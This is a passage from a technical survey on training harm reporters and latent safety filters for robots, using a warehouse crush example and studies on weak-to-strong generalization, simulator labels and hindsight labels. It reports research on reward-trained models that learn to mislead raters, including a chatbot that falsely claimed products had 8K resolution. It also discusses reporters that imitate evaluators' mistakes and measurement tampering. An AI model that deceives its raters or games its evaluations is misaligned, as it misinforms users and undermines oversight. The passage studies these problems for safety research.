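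Later filters use other training signals. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, the classifier outputs a probability of failure, and the filter also treats a prediction as a failure if the world model's uncertainty about it is too high. Agrawal and colleagues let the user supply a picture of the outcome to avoid. Their filter encodes the picture and counts a latent state as a failure if it is similar enough to the encoding.

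| Task | Source of the labels | What counted as failure | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car (Nakamura and colleagues) | Exact position in the simulator | Car inside a round obstacle | Car stayed safe from 240 of 250 starting points |
| Simulated blocks (Nakamura and colleagues) | Exact block angles in the simulator | A neighbouring block toppled | Failures in 20% of runs, down from 36% |
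| Open bag of sweets (Nakamura and colleagues) | Researchers marking recordings by hand | An apparent spill | Spills in about 26% of runs, down from about 73% |
| Jenga tower (*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*) | Labels for visible hazards | Tower collapsed | Collapse in 8% of replayed failures, against 82% with the earlier filter |
| Simulated car (Agrawal and colleagues) | Exact positions in the simulator | Car too close to the spot in the user's picture | Car stayed safe in 92% of runs, against 91% for a filter built for one fixed obstacle |
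| Sweeping a table (Agrawal and colleagues) | Pixel coordinates of the objects | Objects too close to the spot in the picture | Objects almost always kept the required distance |

In both simulated tasks of Nakamura and colleagues, the simulator decided what counted as a failure, so the good results there are no evidence about human judgment. For the bag of sweets, the researchers went through 1,300 recordings and marked "apparent failures" themselves. They suggest that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could take over this work. That would save time, but a model looking at the same images couldn't see inside a closed box either. In the sweeping task, people supply the picture. A user can easily photograph chocolates in the wrong place, but a photograph of a closed box looks the same whether or not the goods inside are broken.

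Every failure in the table is visible on camera. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes its labels in the main text as marking visible hazards, and in an appendix as indicating whether the true but unknown state has violated safety. The two descriptions give the same label for a collapsed tower but would give different labels in the warehouse, and none of these experiments includes a case like the warehouse. The results are good evidence that filters can learn to prevent visible failures, but a direct translator and a human simulator would score the same on such tasks.

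Labels for visible harm can produce a warning before the harm is visible. In one test with the simulated blocks, the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. The value function, which looks ahead inside the world model, turned negative at step 14, when they had just begun to tip. The filter could learn this without any label for "about to fall" because the fall eventually appears on camera. When goods break inside a box, however, the labeller never sees a later frame that shows the damage.

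The world model also limits how well a filter works. When Nakamura and colleagues tried the Skittles filter on bags of classic and peanut M&M's, it did not prevent the spills. They suspect that the encoder treated the new bags much like the old one, while the transition model had never learned how the stiffer bags move. If so, better spill labels would not have helped.

Some filters come with a statistical guarantee, and it matters what the guarantee refers to. Agrawal and colleagues set their similarity threshold by *conformal prediction*, a method that uses held-out labelled examples to choose a cut-off so that

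$$\Pr(\text{flagged}\mid\text{labelled as failure})\ \geq\ 1-\alpha.$$

They used $\alpha=0.1$ for the sweeping robot. A warehouse reporter calibrated this way on the viewers' labels would flag at least 72 of the 80 visible crushes on average, but could miss all 20 hidden ones without violating the guarantee.

### Labellers who know more than the viewer

If the problem is that the viewer knows too little, an obvious remedy is to find a labeller who knows more. Christiano and colleagues worked through several versions of this idea as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which that method would fail.

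Their first candidate was the operator who had just tampered with the camera. In the warehouse, a worker could likewise steer the arm to crush goods inside a box without denting the box, and then label the lift. The training set would then include correctly labeled hidden crushes, which the viewers' labels don't provide.

The breaker replied with a reporter that simulates an ideal observer. This reporter would mislabel an operator's trick only if the predictor had also missed the tampering, in which case the direct translator would be wrong too. So no example in the training set would favour the direct translator over this reporter.

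The builder next gave the operator AI assistants. Researchers have proposed training such assistants on tasks that split into smaller and smaller parts, until a person can check each part directly. Christiano and colleagues generously assumed that this works and that the assistants honestly explain what they discover. In their counterexample, the predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of its parameters to fit data, while humans and their assistants get theirs by reasoning and experiment. Gradient descent may require far fewer resources for some kinds of knowledge. They compare a model that predicts how a protein folds with one that can explain why it folds that way, and think the second could well take far more resources to train. Developers with a limited budget would then have assistants that understand less than the predictor does, and a reporter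 could learn to simulate a human helped by those assistants.

*Imitative generalization* is meant to close the gap by letting humans adopt the result of gradient descent. It searches over changes to a person's picture of the world, training a model to predict what the person would expect after each change, and selects the change that leads to the best predictions. The person then uses this improved picture to operate the vault and label the recordings. The breaker pointed out that the picture with the best predictions might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond is there.

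These counterexamples show that each method can fail, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could conceive of a single way it might fail. A warehouse operator may not need that guarantee. If workers can stage most of the ways a robot arm breaks things inside boxes, operator labels could make the reporter much more useful, even though they would not cover an attack that no human understands. In practice, the harder question is whether staged crushes resemble accidental ones.

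### Does a capable model copy its supervisor's mistakes?

The theorems on fallible evaluators describe optimal agents, and real training usually stops short of the optimum. *Weak-to-strong generalization* experiments measure what happens in practice, using a weaker model in place of the human overseer. In the formal set-up of *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a trained weak model $f_{\text{weak}}$ labels each example $x_i$ with $\hat y_i=\operatorname{sign}(f_{\text{weak}}(x_i))$, and the strong model learns from the pairs $(x_i,\hat y_i)$ without seeing any true label. The experimenters have the true labels, so they can check afterwards which of the weak model's mistakes the strong model learned. Measurement tampering, where a system causes its sensors to show a good outcome that did not occur, is a special case in which the sensors are the weak supervisor.

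Burns, Izmailov and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with *Weak-to-strong generalization*. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, their strong students corrected some, but not all, of their teachers' errors. Students that received extra training on unlabelled material related to the task before seeing the weak labels recovered the true answers more reliably. One explanation is that the extra training made the right concept more prominent inside the model, so that "the true answer" became a simpler fit to the labels than "the true answer with this teacher's mistakes".

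This suggests that a few wrong labels need not turn a harm reporter from a direct translator into a human simulator. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) states the assumption behind this, which is that the strong model already represents the task well and the weak supervisor only has to bring out what it has learned. A world model that predicts the hidden crushes meets that condition. But it also predicts what the camera will show, and the viewers' verdict follows almost directly from that. The actual harm and the viewers' verdict are therefore both available in the latent state, and the weak labels fit the verdict better.

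Burns and colleagues recommended training on the weak labels only briefly. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses this method in a statistical model where the weak labels are biased, and proves that the resulting estimator is not *consistent*, meaning that it does not approach the true function as the amount of data grows. Mixing the weak labels with data from a related task does not generally help, because those data are also biased. The result holds only within that model, but it agrees with the warehouse example, where more recordings from the same viewers would never reveal what is in the boxes.

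In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that when the data changed between training and use, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the strong model less accurate than its weak supervisors. Their alternative learns how much weight to give each of several weak models while it trains the strong one. It beat the other methods by more than 30% on shifted data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. Harm reporters are likely to face such shifts, because developers train them on lifts that people can judge and need them most for lifts that people can't. Weighting the supervisors could help if some of them had looked inside the boxes, but not if they had all judged from the same video.

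Developers can also avoid the supervisor's mistakes by using only easy examples, as in the SmartVault strategy of training on scenes that anyone can follow. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested a version of this for language models in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They trained models on easy questions, such as science questions for schoolchildren, and found that these models often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The models had evidently not learned to answer as a schoolchild would, which is some evidence that training can favour telling the truth over imitating a human when the data fit both. But the models had already read a great deal of correct advanced science, whereas a reporter that reads a robot's latent state has no comparable store of correct answers about the insides of boxes.

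### Reports that people find convincing

A reporter can't change the labels on a fixed set of lifts, but if it writes explanations that people rate, it can improve its score by finding arguments whose flaws the raters miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people approve of. Human judges had limited time to check answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. They approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, but the answers were not correct more often, and the judges became worse at noticing wrong ones. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, since training rewarded only approval.

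Asking raters whether a harm report is convincing is risky because a report such as "the gripper pressed the sides, but the padding absorbed the force" may satisfy someone who can't open the box to check. Operators can reduce this risk by collecting the viewers' verdict on the lift before anyone sees the report, then scoring the report against that verdict. The labels will still contain the viewers' mistakes, but the reporter can't add to them.

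### Asking for a better evaluator than any in training

A warehouse version of *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* would tell the reporter whether each label came from a viewer, a clerk who checked the top layer of the box, or a clerk who emptied it. It would then ask the reporter for the verdict a perfect inspector would give. Two small experiments with language models test whether such a request works.

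The first concerned political bias. The researchers produced 3,240 pairs of prompts on political topics and, for each prompt, four responses in different editorial styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on these responses, with each response's style described in the prompt. At test time, they asked for an "unbiased" perspective, a description that never appeared in training. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the response pairs as even-handed. The figure was 49.8% without the descriptions and 49.4% with randomly shuffled descriptions, so the improvement came from matching each description to the right response, not from the extra text.

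The judge and the model that wrote the training responses belong to the same family, so the judge may have favoured familiar patterns, and the researchers treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction. The original model, without any fine-tuning, scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. The method therefore recovered some of the fairness lost through biased training but did not improve on the original model.

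The other experiment used simple arithmetic. A user claims a result for a one-digit addition, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has to say whether it is correct. The training reward depends on how suggestible the imagined evaluator is, expressed as a number $s$:

| The user's sum | Model accepts it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 or $s$, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

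During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt showed it as a suggestibility of 33% to 100%. At test time, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%. The rate of false agreement fell to 21.6% on average, compared with 47.9% for training without the descriptions, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The model learned to respond to the description in six of the nine training runs, but kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

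The reward rule makes this test easier than a hidden-harm case. Whenever $s$ is below 1, rejecting a wrong sum earns more than accepting it, so half of the training range rewarded the right answer, and the prompt showed the model which half it was in. The model trained without descriptions didn't have that information. Averaged over the whole range, accepting a wrong sum earned it exactly 1, the same as rejecting it, so training favored neither answer on average. Its rate of false agreement ended up close to the untrained model's 47.4%. In a hidden-harm case, every human viewer rewards the wrong answer, and no part of the training range rewards the right one.

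The political experiment is closer to that situation, because none of the four training styles was even-handed. But their biases ran in opposite directions, so the unbiased answer lay between the examples. People who watch warehouse videos all err in the same direction, towards "no harm", so a reporter trained on their labels would have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it has seen to reach the truth. A series of labellers who each find more of the hidden damage might reveal a trend it could extrapolate, but nobody has yet tested this with a world model.

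The researchers raise two objections themselves. First, a model may treat the description as a clue to which real evaluator is at work and ignore a description that sounds implausible, such as one of a perfect inspector. They think the model will take the description seriously at least to some extent, but say they are uncertain. Second, the descriptions may be wrong. They reply that it is easier to describe how feedback is flawed than to give flawless feedback. That is plausible for a known weakness, such as a clerk who checks only the top layer. It helps less with damage that no labeller has ever noticed, because the operators then don't know there is a flaw to describe.

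## What does exact simulator state add, and where does it stop?

A simulator can supply labels for damage that no camera shows. To compute each frame, it tracks where every object is, how fast it is moving and how hard it presses on its neighbours. The warehouse operators could build a simulated copy of the robot, the boxes and the goods, and log the largest force $F_{\max}$ on any item during a lift. A short rule then turns the log into a label,

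$$y=\mathbf{1}\big[F_{\max}>F_{\text{crush}}\big],$$

where $F_{\text{crush}}$ is the force at which goods of that kind break. With this rule, all 20 hidden crushes get the label "harm", even though the boxes look intact in the simulated camera images.

The reporter has to reproduce the label from a latent state built from camera images, without receiving the force itself, so that it can later run on a robot that has only a camera.

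### Privileged information and privileged teachers

Privileged information can also come from sources other than a simulator. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, describe a teacher who gives a student explanations, comments and comparisons along with examples and correct answers. Ordinary training data are pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ of an input and a label. Privileged information turns them into triplets $(x_i,x_i^*,y_i)$, where $x_i^*$ is additional information available only during training. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides based on that work, gives a medical example. The input is a patient's current symptoms, the label is the outcome of a treatment after a year, and the privileged information is how the symptoms develop over three months. A doctor choosing a treatment can't know how the symptoms will develop, but that information can help a learning method identify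 which current symptoms matter.

*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) describes two ways this speeds up learning. The teacher can correct the student's idea of which examples are similar, or pass on knowledge directly. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives conditions under which the student learns much faster. But the student's final rule still depends only on $x$, so faster learning does not help when $x$ lacks the information needed to answer a question.

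Exact simulator state can supply either $y$ or $x^*$ in the triplet. The force log determines the label $y$, and a record of where in the box the force peaked could serve as $x^*$.

Driving researchers went further and used exact state to build a teacher that acts. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, first trained a "privileged agent" in CARLA, a driving simulator. It saw a map with the exact lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and learned to imitate a hand-written autopilot by predicting the next points the car should drive through. A second agent, which saw only a camera image and the car's speed, then learned to match the teacher by minimising

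$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert T(f(I,v))-f^*(M,v)\big\rVert_1,$$

where $I$ is the image, $v$ the speed, $M$ the exact map, $f$ the student, $f^*$ the teacher, and $T$ a conversion from camera to map coordinates. Both agents also received a navigation command such as "turn left".

Exact state was valuable mainly because it let the teacher label situations missing from the original recordings. In a town and weather not used in training, a camera agent trained directly on the autopilot's driving completed 20% of routes, and the simplest version with a teacher completed 16%. Success rose to 96% when the teacher also showed what it would do under every other navigation command, and to 100% when the student drove for itself and the teacher supplied the correct label wherever the student ended up. *Coaching a Teachable Student* (2023) continues this work with a teacher that sees similar exact information.

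Harm labels offer the same opportunity. The warehouse operators can restart a simulated lift from the same position, try a firmer grip or a faster swing, and get a correct label each time. A planner compares many plans that nobody has executed, so labels for these variations are probably more useful than extra recordings of ordinary lifts.

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a translator, training one network to reconstruct the exact map from the camera image and a second to drive from the reconstruction. The reconstructed maps were quite good on held-out recordings, but images only slightly unlike the training data produced wrong maps, and the system completed 30–39% of routes. Adding recordings with deliberately disturbed driving raised this to 58–65%. A harm reporter could have the same weakness, so operators should also test it on the situations the planner leads to.

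### How well do filters trained on simulator labels work?

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* used simulator labels for four tasks. The table shows results for a filter built on a compact version of DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large, general image collection. The violation count is the number of time steps spent in a failure state, averaged over 50 episodes.

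| Simulated task | What counted as failure | Violations per episode without a filter | Violations per episode with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl | Robot's hand touches the bowl | 4.98 | 0.42 |
| Car steers around two obstacles | Distance to the nearest obstacle too small | 8.18 | 0.60 |
| Car drives to a goal among hazards | Collision with a hazard | 61.06 | 30.68 |
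| Car follows another car in CARLA | Collision between the two cars | Not tested | Not tested |

These gains depended on adjusting the encoder while training the filter. With the encoder frozen, the same design still had 4.96 violations per episode in the obstacle task. In the task with hazards, the filter also reduced the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal from 100% to 26%.

Matching the simulator's labels well did not guarantee a good filter. In the humanoid task, a failure classifier using a larger version of the DINOv2 encoding had a correlation of 0.62 with the true labels, compared with 0.45 for the compact version. Yet the filter built on the larger encoding still had 4.62 violations per episode, hardly fewer than with no filter. The researchers suspect that the larger encoding makes it harder to learn the value function, which has to look ahead from the current state.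 An overseer therefore can't conclude from a reporter's accuracy on labelled states alone that the whole system will prevent harm.

### Exact labels can't supply a missing fact

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports the most direct test of exact labels for poorly visible harm. It uses overheating as the harm because an infrared camera measures overheating well and an ordinary colour camera doesn't.

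Kim and colleagues' first task is a simulated vehicle that can drive onto a round hot plate. The simulator tracks the vehicle's heat on a scale from 0 to 1, and the label is "failure" above 0.8. In the infrared images, the vehicle gets brighter as it heats up. In the colour images, it looks burnt only after it has left the plate. They trained one world model on the colour images from 4,000 random drives and another on both kinds of image. They then placed a cool, stationary vehicle on the plate and let each safety filter take over.

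The filter with infrared images accelerated the vehicle off the plate in time. The colour-only filter kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated. Both had learned from exact labels, but the colour-only world model showed signs of failure only when the vehicle left the plate, so staying there kept those signs out of its predictions. This behaviour resembles that of a human simulator, although the labels included no human judgments.

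In the second task, a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 sessions in which a person controlled the arm. They labelled a moment as a failure if the average brightness of the wax in an infrared camera's image exceeded a threshold. In 20 trials, the colour-only filter lifted the pan away from the heat 3 times, while the filter that could use both cameras lifted it every time.

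A third world model received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images during training, so the infrared images were privileged information in the sense of $x^*$. Its filter also lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Since the latent state carries a memory of earlier images and actions, the model could learn how heat builds up and how lifting the pan affects it. But it couldn't measure the current temperature. Its filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, often much earlier than necessary, while the filter with infrared input intervened just before the threshold.

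Operators would like to know in advance whether a latent state can support the labels. Kim and colleagues propose to measure the *mutual information* between an observation $X$ and the label $Y$,

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Y\mid X)$ the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. They estimate a lower bound by training a simple classifier and subtracting its average prediction loss from $H(Y)$. For the simulated vehicle, the estimate was 18% of the total uncertainty for colour images and 91% for infrared. Ordinary accuracy made the two look much closer, at 86% and 98%, because most moments are safe and a classifier can get those right without knowing much about heat.

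The errors in the wax task show how a world model with respectable accuracy can still produce a bad filter. Predicting 16 steps ahead, the colour-only model and the one with infrared both missed about a fifth of the failures. But the colour-only model also raised false alarms for about 16% of safe outcomes, compared with less than 1% for the infrared model. In one recorded lift, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that raising the pan would lead to failure, and a filter trained on such predictions has no incentive to raise the pan.

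Kim and colleagues also tested a robot pouring rice from an opaque bottle, a problem similar to the closed box. The camera reveals little about whether rice is left in the bottle, but a touch sensor in the gripper gives more evidence. They calibrated both filters to let through at most 12% of the actions that cause a spill. The colour-only filter then had to intervene whenever the predicted probability of a spill reached 2%, compared with 24% for the filter with touch. Calibration can therefore compensate for missing information, but only by making the robot stop more often.

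### Visible to the camera but lost in the latent state

A fact can also be lost after the camera has recorded it. Mootz and colleagues had a planner steer a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images, and the simulator recorded every contact between the ball and the block or a wall. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same planned action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

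| Where the safety labels enter | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model's own training | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first design failed on every pair because the world model's latent state contained almost no information about the block. Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little. All three filters accepted only about 2% of hazards overall, as their calibration required, but this average did not show the first filter's poor performance on hazards involving the block.

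Mootz and colleagues also measure how much caution a latent state forces on a filter. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ dangerous examples, the *overlap* is

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\geq1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

the share of safe examples that fall into a cell with at least one dangerous example. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions if it is to accept none of the recorded hazards. Suppose the warehouse world model groups the 20 hidden crushes with 180 of the 900 harmless lifts. Catching every hidden crush would then mean stopping 180 harmless lifts, an overlap of 20%. In the maze, the overlap was 96–97% for the ordinary world model and 44–46% for the separate encoder.

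The comparison covers one environment and one world model, so joint training may work better elsewhere. It does show that operators can't assume a world model will keep a fact just because the labels depend on it.

### Somebody has to write the harm rule

Simulator state is exact, but a person decides which states count as harm. The original CARLA benchmark counted a trip as successful if the car reached its destination in time, even if it hit something or ran a red light. Chen and colleagues' camera agent scored 100% on this benchmark in a new town and new weather, but they had to count collisions separately. A reporter trained on the benchmark's labels would learn that a trip with a crash can be a success.

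The labelling rule can also change while the simulator's positions remain equally exact. Mootz and colleagues first labelled an action dangerous if the ball touched something while braking after the action, and later included contacts during the action itself. They trained all their encoders and classifiers on the earlier labels but used the later ones for the final evaluation.

In the warehouse, suppose the operators' rule is based only on force that the gripper applies through the cardboard. In 4 of the 20 hidden crushes, a heavy item slides onto a light one, so the rule labels these lifts "no harm". Scored against these labels, the direct translator makes 4 errors, and a reporter that predicts the rule's output makes none. The second reporter is an evaluation simulator even though no human judged any lift.

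A written rule has a practical advantage over a viewer's judgment because operators can read it, inspect the cases close to its threshold and have other people look for omissions. If they stored the full simulator log, they can correct the rule and recompute every label without repeating a lift. They can fix only the omissions that someone notices, and only if the simulator models the relevant kind of damage.

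### Scripted people and simulated cardboard

Humans also choose the scenes in a simulator, and people are the hardest part of a scene to simulate. Version 0.9.5 of CARLA, on which Chen and colleagues reported their main results, had no working pedestrians. The next version changed the graphics and the pedestrian behaviour. After retraining for this version, their camera agent completed 39% of routes in dense traffic in a new town and new weather, down from 85%.

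Several things probably contributed to this drop. The privileged teacher, which had an exact map, completed only 45% of those routes, and the built-in autopilot completed 59%, so perception wasn't the only difficulty. On empty streets, the teacher still completed every route while the camera agent completed 70%, which suggests that the new graphics mattered too. Chen and colleagues also found that an older driving system did about equally well in new weather with and without working pedestrians, so adding pedestrians doesn't always make the task harder. The results do show that a success rate can depend heavily on the version of the simulator.

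Even a simulated road user that moves can be far from realistic. In the CARLA task from *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, the car in front followed its lane under a simple controller. The collision label is exact for encounters with that car, but it provides no evidence about a driver who brakes in surprise. If a simulated warehouse worker always stays on a marked path, the reporter never gets an example of a worker reaching under the robot arm for a fallen parcel.

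The physical simulation may be wrong as well. If simulated jars break at 40 newtons and real ones at 30, a lift that applies 35 newtons is labeled "no harm" in the simulator but breaks a jar in the warehouse. Real images also differ from simulated ones, so the encoder may produce latent states unlike any in the reporter's training data. Adjusting the encoder to real images can help, but it changes the meaning of the latent states for every component that reads them. This problem arose even within simulation in the tests of pre-trained vision models, where adjusting the encoders made the already trained transition models unusable.

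These studies provide little evidence about transfer to reality. Chen and colleagues expected that existing methods could move their camera agent to a real car but left the demonstration to future work, and the vision-model and maze experiments took place entirely in simulation. The wax experiment suggests avoiding this problem by putting extra sensors on a real robot during training. Warehouse operators could place pressure sensors inside a few hundred test boxes to get labels from real cardboard, but they would have to carry out every lift and pay for the goods they break.

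### True labels do not reward a faithful report of a wrong prediction

Now suppose the simulator, the harm rule and the latent state are all good enough, but the world model makes mistakes. It fails to predict 5 of the 20 hidden crushes and gets everything else right. The direct translator reports the model's predictions, so it flags 95 lifts, while the simulator labels 100 as "harm".

| Reporter | Lifts flagged | Disagreements with the true labels | Disagreements with the world model's predictions |
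|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Reporter that corrects the world model | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Human simulator | 80 | 20 | 15 |

A direct translator still scores better on true labels than a human simulator does, but a reporter that corrects the world model's mistakes scores better than either. The theorem that honest and truthful answers coincide doesn't apply here, because it assumes the agent's best guesses are correct.

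To correct the world model, the reporter needs some sign of when the model is wrong. For example, all 5 missed crushes might involve glass jars, and the latent state might show which boxes contain jars. If the world model predicts no harm for $n$ lifts of jars, including these 5, a reporter that flags all $n$ removes 5 errors and adds $n-5$. If training counts all errors equally, flagging these lifts helps only when $n$ is less than 10.

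The hinge loss used in many latent safety filters makes second-guessing much more attractive, because it averages over safe and failed examples separately. With 900 safe lifts and 100 crushes, flagging all the jars lowers the loss if

$$\frac{5}{100}>\frac{n-5}{900},$$

which holds for any $n$ below 50. With 30 such lifts, for example, the reporter would do better by raising 25 false alarms than by repeating the world model's 5 mistakes.

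With such corrections, however, a warning no longer shows what the world model predicted. The operators need to change how the planner scores its plans if the world model predicted the crush and the planner chose the lift anyway, but they need to improve the world model if it missed the crush. The corrections may also become outdated when the operators retrain the world model and its mistakes change.

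The latent states used for training affect how much the reporter can learn to second-guess the world model's forecasts. In the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained their classifier on latent states that the encoder produced from actual observations, and the filter then applied it to predicted states. If the actual images show the failure, the label and the latent state agree, so the classifier has little opportunity to learn how the forecasts go wrong. In the rice task, they trained the classifier on the world model's predictions up to 13 steps ahead and labelled these with what really happened, so it could learn to correct typical forecasting errors.

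Operators who want a direct translator therefore have some reason to train on encoded observations. They would need to check that the reporter is also accurate on predicted latent states, which may look different from encoded ones. The method loses much of its advantage for hidden crushes, because the observations show only an intact box even after the lift, so the encoder has to rely on the world model's inferences.

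### When the world model is confidently wrong

A reporter can't learn to correct a mistake that never occurred in training. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, created such a case with a simulated car. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives with correct collision labels and then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The world model kept predicting the old speed. Three earlier types of latent safety filter reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

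Two of these filters had warning signals that responded late. One used the method from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, which compares the predictions of several models and treats strong disagreement as a sign of danger. The models made similar errors, so disagreement stayed low until the collision. The other filter compared its safety estimate with a second estimate computed from the same world model. The two estimates can be consistent even when both are wrong, and its signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery zone.

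Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes next. If $\hat z_t$ is the predicted latent state and $z_t$ the one inferred after the new observation, the prediction error is $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert_2$. Recent errors determine a radius $q$, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the worst value within that radius of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert_2\leq q}V(z).$$

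When the predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the filter became more cautious, and the car steered away in time.

A further test of the method used a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The test replayed recorded throws that had missed the bin and counted how many each filter could rescue. When the world model received outdated images, the best of the earlier filters rescued half as many throws as the new method. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the older filter that measures disagreement between models also rescued many throws, so disagreement is a useful warning signal in some unfamiliar situations.

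Cao and Bansal point out that their filter is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety. It adapts only after observing an error, which may be too late if the first error breaks something. It could also miss hidden damage. If the world model predicts an intact box and the camera shows one, the prediction error can stay small even though the goods inside are crushed, and the operators would find out only by opening the box.

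## Do outcomes observed later reveal the truth?

A hindsight label is based on a measurement instead of a forecast. For example, a clerk might open the box after a lift and check the goods. Because the label depends on the condition of the goods and not on what someone could conclude from the video, it can penalise a human simulator for missing crushed goods that the video doesn't show.

Hindsight labels also work well when harm depends on chance. Suppose one kind of lift breaks the goods three times in ten, depending on how they have settled in the box. Someone labelling the lift in advance would have to estimate that risk. A clerk who inspects many such boxes afterwards records "harm" for about 30% of them, and a reporter trained to give accurate probabilities learns to answer 0.3. Each of the clerk's labels is correct, because it records what happened to one box.

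### Failed grasps as labels

ContactGuard, the monitor that can abort a grasp before contact, learned from labels of this kind for the grasps of a two-armed robot. Zheng and colleagues let the world model start half a second before the gripper closes and predict 30 steps ahead, to half a second after. From the predicted latent state $\hat z$, the monitor computes

$$P(\text{fail}\mid\hat z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}\tilde z+b)}},$$

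where $\tilde z$ is $\hat z$ with each number rescaled to the average and spread of the training data. The latent state has 384 numbers, so training has to find only 384 weights $w$ and one offset $b$, and a few hundred labelled attempts were enough for this.

Zheng and colleagues then ran 50 new attempts for each task. When the monitor signaled an abort, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open and then continued, so the researchers could see whether the grasp would have failed. The last two columns give the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, one for ContactGuard and the other for a classifier that reads the current latent state instead of the predicted one.

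| Object | Failures caught | Successful grasps flagged | Predicted state | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.960 | 0.829 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.966 | 0.843 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.930 | 0.833 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.904 | 0.862 |

In total, the monitor caught 82 of 94 failures and flagged 13 of 106 successful grasps. Adding the prediction clearly improved on the current view alone. Part of the gain comes from the planned actions, since a classifier given the current state and those actions directly came close to ContactGuard for the box and the towel. It did clearly worse for the cup and the pencil, and larger networks with the same inputs did not close the gap.

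Another test kept the camera images from successful grasps but replaced the planned actions with actions from a failed attempt. The predicted probability of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. The prediction therefore depends on what the robot is about to do, as an overseer would want from a harm reporter.

These results don't show how such a reporter would handle hidden harm. A missed cup or a slipping towel is easy to see shortly after the gripper closes, so someone watching the recording would probably assign the same label as someone inspecting the object. ContactGuard is also meant only for events whose outcome is settled within the next short sequence of actions.

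### Raters who learn what happened

Hindsight can also protect labels from persuasion. A person who rates advice before acting on it can reward a confident false promise. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare such ratings with ratings given after the consequences are known. Let $s$ be the state of the world after a conversation with a chatbot and $U(s)$ the benefit the user can expect from there. The two kinds of rating then estimate

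$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^{H}}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}[U(s)],$$

where $b^H$ is what the person believes about the world and $P^W$ is what a world model predicts. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the person's beliefs. It can't raise the hindsight value that way if the world model makes its prediction without reading the chatbot's claims.

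Liang and colleagues tested this mainly in a simulated shop. A customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, chose among three products whose features only the chatbot could look up. During training, a large language model played the customer, the rater and the world model. In one condition it rated the conversation immediately, and in the other it first received a simulated outcome of the purchase. They also calculated a true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that missed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

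During training with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. After training with hindsight, it said that none did.

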